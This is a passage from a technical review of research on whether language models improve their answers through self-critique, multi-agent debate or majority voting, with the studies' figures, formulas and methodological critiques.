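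The explanation of "Wait" has a more serious problem. Petrova and Vejsiu measure the relative size of a word's effect on the activations, $\kappa$, and claim that the word triggers correction if

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word with an effect would exceed the threshold. They acknowledge that the threshold has no meaning when $\rho$ is above 1, but under their theory, a blind spot exists only when $\rho$ is at least 1. To reproduce Tsui's result for "Wait", they set $\rho$ to 0.95, where there should be no blind spot to remove. Their derivation also leads to the opposite inequality, with $\kappa$ below the threshold, yet they conclude that $\kappa$ must be above it. The theory therefore doesn't explain why "Wait" works.

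### Whether changing approach leads to better answers

If models benefit from interrupting themselves, we might expect chains of thought that change approach to reach the right answer more often. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this on more than a million chains in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained small Qwen and Llama models to reason about mathematics, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also on cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They then used GPT-4o to mark where a model switched approach, and its labels for mathematics agreed well with those of human raters.

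Only 6.3% of the chains contained such a change. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, chains with a change were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest. But this comparison exaggerates the difference, because about five in six of the changes came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a change.

In mathematics alone, the model was right in 14.4% of chains with a change and 32.7% of those without. The gap shrank to about 8 percentage points when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem and adjusted for how much randomness they allowed in the model's output. On crosswords, chains with a change did better, but after the same adjustment the difference could have been due to chance.

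Models may change approach because an attempt is already going badly, so the gap in mathematics doesn't show that the change did harm. Still, the results contain no evidence that spontaneous changes made these models more accurate. They didn't reliably help later in training, or when the model was less certain what to write.

This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' account, but the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues' annotator counted any move to a different idea, assumption or viewpoint. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro required both an explicit cue, such as "wait", and a real change of strategy, so they would miss a change the model didn't announce. Their models were also small, and training improved their mathematics scores by only 4 to 8 points, so the models may not have learned to reason as DeepSeek-R1 does.

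Telling the model to reconsider worked better than leaving it to reconsider on its own. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro gave Qwen2.5-1.5B each question a second time, with an added instruction to wait, reconsider and think step by step. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones, for a repair rate of about 23% and a keep rate of about 77%. The gain was larger when the model had been less certain on its first attempt. Accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point on crosswords and barely changed on Rush Hour.

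This fits Tsui's finding that a prompt can bring out corrections a model doesn't make by itself. Trying again can't explain the gain in mathematics, since a second attempt under the same conditions should be right about as often as the first. But d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested only prompts that told the model to reconsider. Without a neutral prompt for comparison, the gain could have come from reconsidering, from the extra writing, or from the instruction to think step by step.

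## Does exchanging arguments beat voting at equal cost?

If debate works because it provides many answers to vote on, it should do no better than a vote that uses the same amount of compute. If any of the other four explanations is right, the exchange itself should add something, such as a caught error or a missing fact. Comparing debate and voting at equal compute is therefore the most direct test of the voting explanation. A tie wouldn't prove that exchanging arguments is useless, though, because debate could correct many errors and extra votes could correct just as many.

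### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test gives debate and voting the same models, the same number of samples and tokens, and equally good prompts. Few experiments match all four.

Three agents that each answer once and revise twice write nine responses, so a vote matched by number of responses counts nine independent answers. Ferreira and colleagues matched debates and votes in this way. Debate still processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because agents read each other's responses before revising. They also found that long debates silently overflowed some models' context windows, which limit how much text a model can take in. With this fixed, debate tied with voting instead of scoring 1.8 points lower.

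The wording of a prompt can affect scores more than the choice of method. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, allowing about six model calls per question. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.7% with Du and colleagues' debate method. With a single answer, it scored 65.3% when the prompt contained little more than the question, and 80.7% when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". Debate looks about nine points better or six points worse than a single answer, depending on that instruction. The comparison with the 80.7% score is unfair to debate, however, because Du and colleagues' method doesn't explicitly ask for step-by-step reasoning.

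Reading also has a cost when it competes with reasoning for a fixed number of tokens. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, calculate how much room a debater has left. If the window holds $W$ tokens, the question takes $q$, fixed overhead takes $c$, and each of the other $n-1$ agents sends a message of $m$ tokens, the agent can use

$$g = W - q - c - (n-1)m$$

tokens to reason. Suppose the window holds 2,000 tokens, the question and overhead take 200, and each message takes 250. An agent in a group of three has 1,300 tokens left, and an agent in a group of seven has only 300. An agent that votes without reading anything always has 1,800.

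An agent that runs out of room often fails to reach an answer, and a vote can't make up for this if the right answer becomes less likely than the most common wrong one. Let $\beta$ be the probability that an agent is right, and $c_w$ the share of its wrong answers that go to the most common error. The right answer leads only if

$$\beta > \frac{c_w}{1+c_w}.$$

If half of all wrong answers agree, $\beta$ must exceed one third. Nguyen and colleagues' formula gave a best group size of about five for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K in one setting, while a group of eight had too little room to reason.

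One study compared debate with voting in 980 settings, using five open models and four tasks. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%. Voting's lead was largest when the window was tight and nearly disappeared when it was loose. The loose settings are a better guide to the value of exchanging arguments, because a tight window penalises reading messages, regardless of their content.

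### Debates among copies

Ferreira and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, with 23 open models and 100 questions per task. Debates among three copies of a model beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. A vote among nine samples did about as well as debate on GSM8K and MMLU, and 2.3 points better on CommonsenseQA.

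*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate only slightly better than voting on average, because losses on many questions offset most of the wins on others. A system that could predict which questions would benefit could debate only those. The paper tried to predict this from three initial votes, but this method identified questions where debate was safe rather than useful.

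Debate did worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests. With GPT-4o-mini, voting beat Du and colleagues' debate method on six of the seven benchmarks where votes could be counted, and lost only on MATH, by 74.0% to 75.4%. But the voters had the step-by-step instruction. On MMLU, that instruction probably accounts for most of voting's 7.4-point lead over debate, because voting scored only 1.4 points higher than a single step-by-step answer.

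### Debates among different models

Zhang and colleagues propose mixing models as a remedy. Each time an agent responded, their program randomly chose either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B to write the response. With Du and colleagues' method, mixed debates averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for debates using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% for those using only Llama. Mixing also beat the better single-model debate with two of the other three methods they tried, but scored 1.7 points lower with the third.

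The reported 6.4% gain for the mixed debate is measured against the average of the two single-model debates. That is a weak baseline, because anyone choosing a model would use the better one. A stronger baseline, also reported in the paper, is a single step-by-step answer from GPT-4o-mini. It averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks, slightly more than the mixed debate, and used a fraction of the compute. The experiment also didn't compare the mixed debate with a vote among the same two models, so it can't show whether exchanging arguments contributed anything.

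Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting, using nine responses for each. They formed 80 teams of three different models and had each team debate, then had the same models answer independently and vote. Debate scored 1.04 points lower on average, with a median difference of zero, and scored higher than voting in 83 of 320 comparisons. Team accuracy rose with the accuracy of the members but not with their variety.

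Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, instead compared the vote before debate with the vote after two rounds. They used ten teams of three agents, made up of various combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. This test favours debate, which used three times as many responses. The table gives the change in percentage points when agents debated. The equal-cost columns are from Ferreira and colleagues, and the opening-vote columns from Wynn and colleagues.

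| Task | Copies: equal-cost vote | Copies: opening vote | Mixed: equal-cost vote | Mixed: opening vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +0.2 | −3.4 to +2.8 | Vote ahead | −6.8 to +4.4 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | −0.3 | −9.2 to +0.8 | No clear difference | −12.0 to +5.6 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | −2.3 | −5.0 to −0.8 | Vote ahead | −8.0 to −0.8 |

Debate lowered accuracy on common-sense questions for all ten teams but raised it in mathematics for six of them. One likely reason is that a debater can check a calculation but often has nothing to check in a common-sense question. Zhang and colleagues print a debate about the feeling of having fun, in which two agents first chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading one another's answers, all three switched, so the majority answer changed from "pleasure" to "laughter" without any new evidence.

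Mixed teams did better or worse depending on which models they included. A team of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas gained 4.4 points in mathematics and 3.0 on MMLU. Most of the large losses were in teams that included Mistral, which answered only about a third of the MMLU questions correctly by itself. A team of two GPT-4o-minis and one Mistral lost accuracy on all three tasks, even though the stronger model was in the majority.

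### Conformity

Agents in Wynn and colleagues' debates changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The fewer other agents shared an agent's right answer, the more likely it was to give that answer up.

An agent that disagrees with all the others is often wrong, and a weak model debating stronger ones should usually defer to them.

Wynn and colleagues tried to discourage conformity by telling the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their payoff. This did not significantly reduce the number of right answers that agents abandoned, and in many cases increased it. The payoff existed only in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence of what training with real rewards would do.

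*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal representations of four models to see whether agents that give in to their peers have changed their minds. Each agent first completed a statement alone, then faced peers who all disagreed. Agents that adopted the majority's answer still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer, so a consensus may overstate how far agents have persuaded one another. Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 89% of the time when the researchers hid it.

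Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tracked each change of answer as agents debated a logic puzzle. Every character in the puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents had to work out each character's role from what the characters said about one another. Three agents each proposed a full solution, then discussed the characters one at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion. Finally, they voted on each character's role.

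Agents that began a round in a correct majority were still right afterwards more than 97% of the time, but those in a wrong majority seldom corrected themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34.4% of cases, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. Correcting an answer held by a wrong majority had the strongest positive link with a team's final accuracy. Part of that link follows from how votes are counted, since these are the changes that can reverse a wrong vote.

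Wu and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of the arguments. Agents that followed highly rated arguments were right more than 90% of the time, but for agents that did not, that figure was usually below 55%. This suggests that the quality of the arguments matters as well as the number of agents supporting an answer, although DeepSeek-R1 may have rated some arguments highly because their conclusions were right.

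Debate solved far more of these puzzles than voting did. With four characters, a vote on the opening solutions solved 17.3% of the puzzles and debate solved 69.3%. With eight characters, the figures were 3.3% and 36.0%. But the average agent had solved 35.3% of the four-character puzzles before the debate, about twice as many as the vote, presumably because weaker agents often outvoted a stronger one. The strongest agent alone would be a better baseline, particularly as Wu and colleagues conclude that the strongest member limits what a team can achieve.

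The debate also had each agent write about ten responses on a four-character puzzle, compared with one for the opening vote, and led it through the puzzle step by step. A separate supervisor model, such as GPT-5, settled ties. The experiment didn't include a vote with the same number of responses and the same step-by-step procedure, so it can't show how much of the 52-point gain came from exchanging arguments.

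### When the opening answers leave room to improve

Debate can beat the opening vote only on questions that the vote gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues divide these into questions where at least one agent has the right answer, which they call recoverable headroom, and questions where none does. The gain over the opening vote is then

$$\text{gain} = HR + NI - VL.$$

$H$ is the headroom, and $R$ is the share of it that debate recovers. $N$ is the share of questions on which no agent starts with the right answer, and $I$ is the share of those questions that debate solves. $V$ is the accuracy of the opening vote, and $L$ is the share of the vote's right answers that debate changes to wrong ones.

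In the Qwen3-4B group described earlier, 35 of the 300 academic questions were in the headroom. Debate answered 16 of these correctly, along with 2 questions that no agent had initially got right, but it got 6 wrong that the vote had right. The net gain was 12 questions, or four percentage points. Nearly all the gain came from questions that at least one agent had already answered correctly, so the debate mostly helped agents choose among existing answers.

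Headroom and gain had a correlation of 0.77 across 20 pairings of a Qwen3-4B group with a benchmark. The correlation was 0.55 with OLMo3-7B. Both correlations are probably somewhat too high, because Zhao and colleagues calculate headroom and gain by subtracting the accuracy of the same opening vote, so an unlucky vote raises both headroom and gain.

Headroom is also not enough. The four OLMo3-7B groups that lost accuracy in mathematics had between 3.3 and 6.3 points of headroom, but the agents didn't recognise the right answers they were shown. Zhao and colleagues call the step from a set of responses to one final answer the readout, and argue that debate is worthwhile only if the readout can identify a right answer held by a minority. Telling agents to verify one another's answers did not help much. The final score averaged 78.2%, compared with 78.1% when agents were told only to compare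 solutions and revise if needed.

The opening vote counts only four answers, so Zhao and colleagues also compared ordinary debate with a vote among 20 samples. Debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% and 58.2% with OLMo3-7B. This is a better result for debate than Ferreira and colleagues found, but debate's lead with Qwen comes mostly from 60 questions about morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without them, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. Ordinary debate averaged 67.7% on those questions in five later runs, which makes the original scores hard to trust. Debate's lead was most consistent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, at 3.2 points with Qwen and 3.8 with OLMo.

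### Finding errors and writing solutions

*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (Parmar, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger advantage over voting in data cleaning, the work of finding and fixing mistakes in tables. One model, the generator, proposed an output. A second copy of the model, the critic, challenged it, and the generator revised, for up to three rounds.

In one task, Claude 4 Sonnet had to find the faulty cells in 100 tables. Its answers were scored with F1, which combines the share of flagged cells that are faulty with the share of faulty cells that are flagged. F1 was 0.19 for a single answer, 0.18 for a vote among five samples, and 0.47 for debate. Debate used more than twice as many tokens as the vote, but voting among five samples did no better than voting among three, so more votes would probably not have matched debate.

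But voting is poorly suited to this task. A single answer found only 17% of the faulty cells, and a majority vote throws out any cell that only one or two samples flag. A stronger baseline without debate would be to keep every cell that any sample flagged, then check each one.

Prompt wording can account for most of debate's apparent gain, as it did for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model's single answer scored zero on 87 of the 100 tables because a program couldn't read its format, so its F1 was only 0.08, compared with 0.39 for debate. With stricter formatting instructions, a single answer scored 0.37 and debate's advantage almost disappeared.

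Debate had the opposite effect when models wrote cleaning workflows, which are lists of operations on a table. The share of operations that referred to existing columns fell by 1.6 percentage points for Claude and by 12.7 to 15.5 points for the other three models. None of these drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but in a later test on 84 tasks, Claude's share fell significantly, by about seven points. This is a narrow measure of quality, and in the first test the share of table cells that were correct after Claude's workflow ran hardly changed.

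Claude accepted 95% of the critic's suggestions, and about half of the operations it added as a result addressed problems that didn't exist. Parmar and colleagues turn this into a condition for when debate pays. Let $p_g$ be the probability that the generator is right, $p_c$ the probability that the critic judges an item correctly, and $p_r$ the probability that the generator fixes an error once the critic has found it. Debate helps if

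$$(1-p_g)\,p_c\,p_r > p_g\,(1-p_c).$$

In the terms used earlier, the keep rate is $p_c$ and the repair rate is $p_c p_r$. Suppose the critic is right 70% of the time. If the generator is right on 20% of items and fixes every error the critic finds, debate corrects 56% of all items and makes 6% wrong that were right. If the generator is right on 80% of items and fixes only a fifth of the errors the critic finds, debate corrects about 3% and makes 24% wrong.

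Parmar and colleagues report that the condition predicts the direction of the effect in all nine of their tasks and never wrongly predicts a benefit in 19 published comparisons. These results are limited evidence for the condition, because they mostly rated the critic's accuracy as "high" or "low" instead of measuring it, and they already knew the published results. The condition does explain an exception to the contrast between finding errors and writing solutions. When Claude had to supply corrected values for faulty cells, debate raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.47 because the critic could check each value against the table.

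### What the belief-counting model predicts

In Choi and colleagues' model, agents only count one another's answers. The model fits the results at equal cost when the agents are copies of one language model. It explains why Ferreira and colleagues found ties between debate and voting, and why wins and losses cancel out when exchanging arguments doesn't tend to favour the truth.

The counting model doesn't explain why debate so often moves a group away from its opening vote in a consistent direction. In ten of Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then levelled off. Their debates corrected more answers than they spoiled, but using the same number of responses as independent samples improved accuracy at least as much. The model does allow for some of the gain from debate in mixed teams if the better agents hold their beliefs more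 firmly.

The losses that Wynn and colleagues report are also a problem for the model. Copies that count answers should lose only a little accuracy when they vote again after an exchange, yet three copies of Mistral lost 9.2 points on MMLU and three copies of Llama lost 3.8. These agents seem to have moved towards wrong answers more often than they would have by counting.

Parmar and colleagues' error-detection result contradicts the voting view most directly, because extra votes did not improve the score, while adding a critic more than doubled it. The critic checked each flagged cell against the table, which a counting agent never does. This checking is closer to Liu and colleagues' version of the model, where agents add counts of their own after checking an argument.

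Most of the evidence for a tie between exchanging arguments and voting comes from weak models. Zhang and colleagues and Wynn and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, Zhao and colleagues' main tests used models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because stronger ones leave little room for improvement on standard benchmarks. Small models are often poor at checking answers, as Song and colleagues found with Sudoku, so these experiments may understate how much exchange helps models that check well. An equal-cost test of current frontier models would need problems that they still often get wrong.

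## Can a model improve its own answer without outside information?

Self-critique is a stricter test than debate of whether challenging an answer improves it, because there are no other agents to contribute votes or missing knowledge. Researchers call self-critique "intrinsic self-correction" when the model gets no outside information.

Early work reported large gains from it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced the gains in reasoning to the design of the experiments. (The theory of sharpening comes from a different group, whose lead author is also named Huang.)

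### The objections of 2023 and 2024

Two early methods, RCI and Reflexion, relied on an answer key. The model revised an answer only if the key showed that it was wrong, so it kept every right answer (a keep rate of 100%) and accuracy could not fall. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with the key and then without it, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Model | Test | First answer | Revised with key | Revised without key |
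|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Combining facts (HotpotQA) | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | Combining facts (HotpotQA) | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Even the gains with the answer key are weak evidence of self-correction. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so GPT-3.5 would have corrected half its wrong answers by making two random guesses among the options it hadn't tried. That would have raised its accuracy to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers.

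Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its answer to 74.7% of the GSM8K problems, and its changes spoiled more answers than they fixed. The prompt was to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues also tried three more neutral prompts on two other models. After two rounds of revision, GPT-4 Turbo's GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to 90% or 91%. That is a loss of one to three answers out of 200, which shows only that revision didn't help. Revision clearly harmed Llama 2's score, which fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%.

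Other gains came from a weak first prompt. In Madaan and colleagues' task of writing a text that contains 20 to 30 given concepts, the first prompt didn't clearly tell the model to include them all, but the feedback step did. When Huang and colleagues repeated the task with GPT-3.5, self-critique raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt clearly asked for all the concepts, the first draft included 81.8% of them, and self-critique then lowered the share to 75.1%.

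"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also compared debate with voting at an equal number of responses, two years before most of the larger studies that did so. On GSM8K, a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found similar flaws across the literature. Some studies let the model use a search engine to correct an answer but not to write it. Others asked the model for harmless text only when it revised. The survey found no reliable evidence that prompting alone let models correct themselves in general tasks. It identified feedback as the main weakness, because models revised well when the feedback was reliable.

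Kamoi and colleagues allowed for exceptions where answers are easy to check. If someone asks for politicians born in New York, for example, a model can list several names and then check each one separately. They also concluded that fine-tuning could teach self-correction, although many such methods used more than 100,000 training examples.

Developers have since turned mostly to outside information. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new system for revising outputs bases its critique on something external, such as retrieved documents or the results of running code. They also describe a study of nine models translating literature, in which revision mostly improved fluency, style and terminology and corrected the meaning less reliably.

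### Where unaided revision helps now

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, from June 2026, tested five newer models on tasks that differ in how easily a model can check its answer. Proposed solutions to SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, are easy to check. Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge, and a model often has nothing to check its answers against. The table gives accuracy before and after revision, along with keep and repair rates calculated from the study's counts, all as percentages.

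| Model | SAT: accuracy | SAT: keep / repair | Expert questions: accuracy | Expert questions: keep / repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 94 / 50 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 37 / 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 100 / 74 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 23 / 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 99 / 68 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 37 / 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 99 / 58 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 48 / 19 |
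| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for expert questions) | 97.0 → 100 | 100 / 100 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 73 / 16 |

The SAT results show that models can now correct some of their reasoning without outside help. They almost never abandoned a correct solution, and they fixed about half or more of their wrong ones. Retrying alone can't explain gains of 14 to 30 points. But the second response also let the models reason for longer, and the study didn't compare revision with other uses of the extra computation, such as voting.

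On the expert questions, most of the models abandoned more than half of their right answers and still improved, because they had so few right answers to begin with. Only the gains for DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were statistically significant. The questions were multiple-choice, so a model that starts with so few right answers may gain just by switching from a plausible wrong option. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that the models detected their errors.

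The study found a similar pattern within BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated the tasks, and models gained more on those whose answers were rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and those rated as needing more reasoning (0.54). In the word game Codenames, where a clue is not simply right or wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and scored lower as a result.

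Results for open models were more mixed in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, from September 2026. It covers 29 models and three tests: GSM8K, BoolQ, which consists of reading questions, and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. In a separate BoolQ comparison, all five prompts tested lowered average accuracy across 11 models, and the neutral prompt lowered it the least.

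One of the largest gains also seems to come from a weak first answer. Llama-3.1-8B rose by 25.5 points on GSM8K, but only from 17.4% to 43.0%. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, single answers from a model of the same name and size scored 73.9% on that test. Revision probably recovered some of the points the model had lost to an unsuitable prompt or output limit. It also changed 19.1% of the initially correct answers to wrong ones.

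The study then tested whether small classifiers, called gates, could select in advance which answers to revise. The gates were trained on features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% with no revision, 72.3% with revision of every answer, and 86.0% with the gate. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the gate left it at 56.1%.

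These gate results are exploratory, because the surviving records don't confirm that each test used questions the gate hadn't seen in training. For each model and test, the study also chose whether to never revise, always revise, or use the gate. Even then, the final answers were less accurate than the first answers in 10 of 82 cases.

### Noticing an error, finding it and fixing it

To correct an answer deliberately, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the mistake and write a better answer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested these abilities separately in three older models, using 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. The table covers only the problems each model got wrong. In the last column, the model also received a hint it had generated itself about where the error was.

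| Model | Wrong answers | Noticed (%) | Fixed (%) | Fixed with hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5 | 26.8 | 15.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1 | 29.1 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed nearly three times as many wrong answers as it noticed. It must have fixed many of them by solving the problem again, even though it had called the original solution correct when asked. The test includes only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often a model keeps a correct answer. A model that called every answer wrong would get a perfect score for noticing errors.

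Li suggests that stronger models fix fewer of their errors because those errors are deeper, such as misreading a problem rather than making an arithmetic mistake. This is plausible, but DeepSeek's correction rate comes from 5 fixes in 30 attempts, so its true rate could be as high as the others'. The models also classified their own errors. Li reports that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek fixed eight answers with hints and five without them.

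In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) made errors easier to find by having models reason in separate, numbered steps. If a check rejects the answer, the model identifies the first faulty step. A program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the remaining steps. The researchers tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

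The method produced gains of 15% to 31% when answers were checked against an answer key. The text left after the deletion was error-free 36% to 90% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 67% when the models had to quote the faulty passage from ordinary reasoning. The next attempt was 2.7 times as likely to succeed when the remaining text was error-free, though this may be because errors are easier to find in easier problems. The consensus of three Claude models served as the reference for where each error began, and all three agreed in 68% of cases.

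Checking was the weaker ability. Without the answer key, the models rejected 75.7% of wrong answers but also 25.1% of right ones. The procedure corrected 10.8% of initially wrong answers and turned 3.9% of initially right ones wrong. At these rates, it raises accuracy only for a model whose initial accuracy is below about 73%.

The models also became worse at accepting right answers in later rounds. This may be partly because accepted answers leave the procedure, so the remaining problems include those the model had already misjudged. Samanta and colleagues had more success when they passed the model's explanation of what was wrong to the later steps. This nearly doubled the gain for the two GPT-OSS models, but smaller models struggled to use the explanations.

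### Training a model to correct itself

If poor checking is the obstacle, training might remove it. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. Revising then raised the model's score on MATH by only 1.8 points. When the examples also included right answers that stayed the same, the model's revisions never changed whether an answer was correct, so it scored 55.0% both before and after revising.

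Ordinary reinforcement learning led to a similar result. A model can earn the same reward by correcting its first answer or by writing the best first answer it can and leaving it alone, and in training it learned to do the latter. The examples of correction also came from the original model, and what the model learned from them didn't carry over well to the different errors it made after training.

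Kumar and colleagues address both problems with a method called SCoRe, which trains the model on its own attempts in two stages. The first stage rewards a right second answer while penalising changes to the way the model writes its first answer. This makes the model practise correction instead of simply improving its first attempt. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second,

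$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $\alpha$ is 2, the second attempt earns 3 for fixing a wrong answer and 1 for keeping a right one, and it loses 2 for spoiling a right one.

Before training, revision lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, revision raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%. The share of right answers the model kept had risen from 70% to 98%, but the share of wrong answers it corrected had risen only from about 10% to 14.5%, so it had mainly learned to leave right answers alone. On HumanEval, a programming test, the share of wrong answers that Gemini 1.0 Pro corrected rose from 17% to 32% with training, and the gain from revision rose from 3.0 to 12.2 percentage points.

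Part of the improvement on MATH came from better first answers. Training on single answers alone brought first-attempt accuracy to 61.8%, and SCoRe's final score was only 2.6 points higher. But revision beat voting with the same number of responses. A vote among 32 independent answers gained 7.4 points, while drawing 16 answers, revising each one and then voting gained 10.5. The revisions had longer prompts, so the comparison doesn't fully equalise compute.

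The trained model used no outside information when it revised its answers. But it had learned when to change an answer from training rewards that depended on outside information, either an answer key or program tests.

Later methods build checking into a single response. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes SPOC, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model alternate between solving and checking. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to generate, verify and revise, but stops at two rounds of correction because examples with more rounds take a lot of resources to produce. *CoVerRL* (2026) proposes a way to train both checking and correction without an answer key.

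Reasoning models show little of the blind spot described earlier and already largely work this way, so a separate revision has less to fix. In the June study, Gemini Pro gained one to two points on each of the BBEH and expert-question tests. In the September study, Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed 27 answers on GSM8K and spoiled 31, but about half of its first chains of thought were cut off at 1,024 tokens, so that result doesn't show how well it revises finished reasoning.

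Some reasoning models still gain. In the September study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rose by 6.5 points on GSM8K, with a repair rate of 48% and a keep rate of 96%. But long chains of thought leave less room for a separate revision. When *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) used SCoRe as a baseline for reasoning models, including Qwen3, the second attempt had to share space with the entire first attempt, and the model often ran out before finishing.

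### What happens over many rounds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, extend their identity for one round to any number of rounds. Let $k$ be the keep rate, $r$ the repair rate and $a_t$ the accuracy after $t$ rounds. If the rates stay constant,

$$a_t = k\,a_{t-1} + r\,(1-a_{t-1}) = r + (k-r)\,a_{t-1}.$$

Accuracy stops changing when it reaches

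$$L = \frac{r}{1-k+r}.$$

Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by $k-r$, which gives

$$a_t = L - (k-r)^t\,(L-a_0).$$

With a keep rate of 0.95 and a repair rate of 0.20, accuracy approaches a limit of 0.80, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap. A model that starts at 0.60 reaches 0.65 after one round and about 0.75 after five. One that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.875 after one round and about 0.82 after five. The limit is also the accuracy at which a single round produces no net change.

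If the keep rate is 1, the limit is 100% for any repair rate above zero, which is why an answer key makes repeated revision look so effective.

To test the formula, Yang and colleagues measured the two rates in one round, predicted the next several rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. The prompt simply asked the question again. They tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen-Max and five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The predicted and actual curves were close, but the paper gives no numerical measure of the fit. It compares all eight models on only one dataset, BoolQ, and shows results on all eight of its datasets for only two models, Llama3-8B and GLM4-9B.

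In further tests, Llama3-8B approached the same final accuracy from starting accuracies between 0% and 100%. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", its accuracy on GSM8K fell towards a limit below where it started, as the formula predicts when a prompt lowers the keep rate too far.

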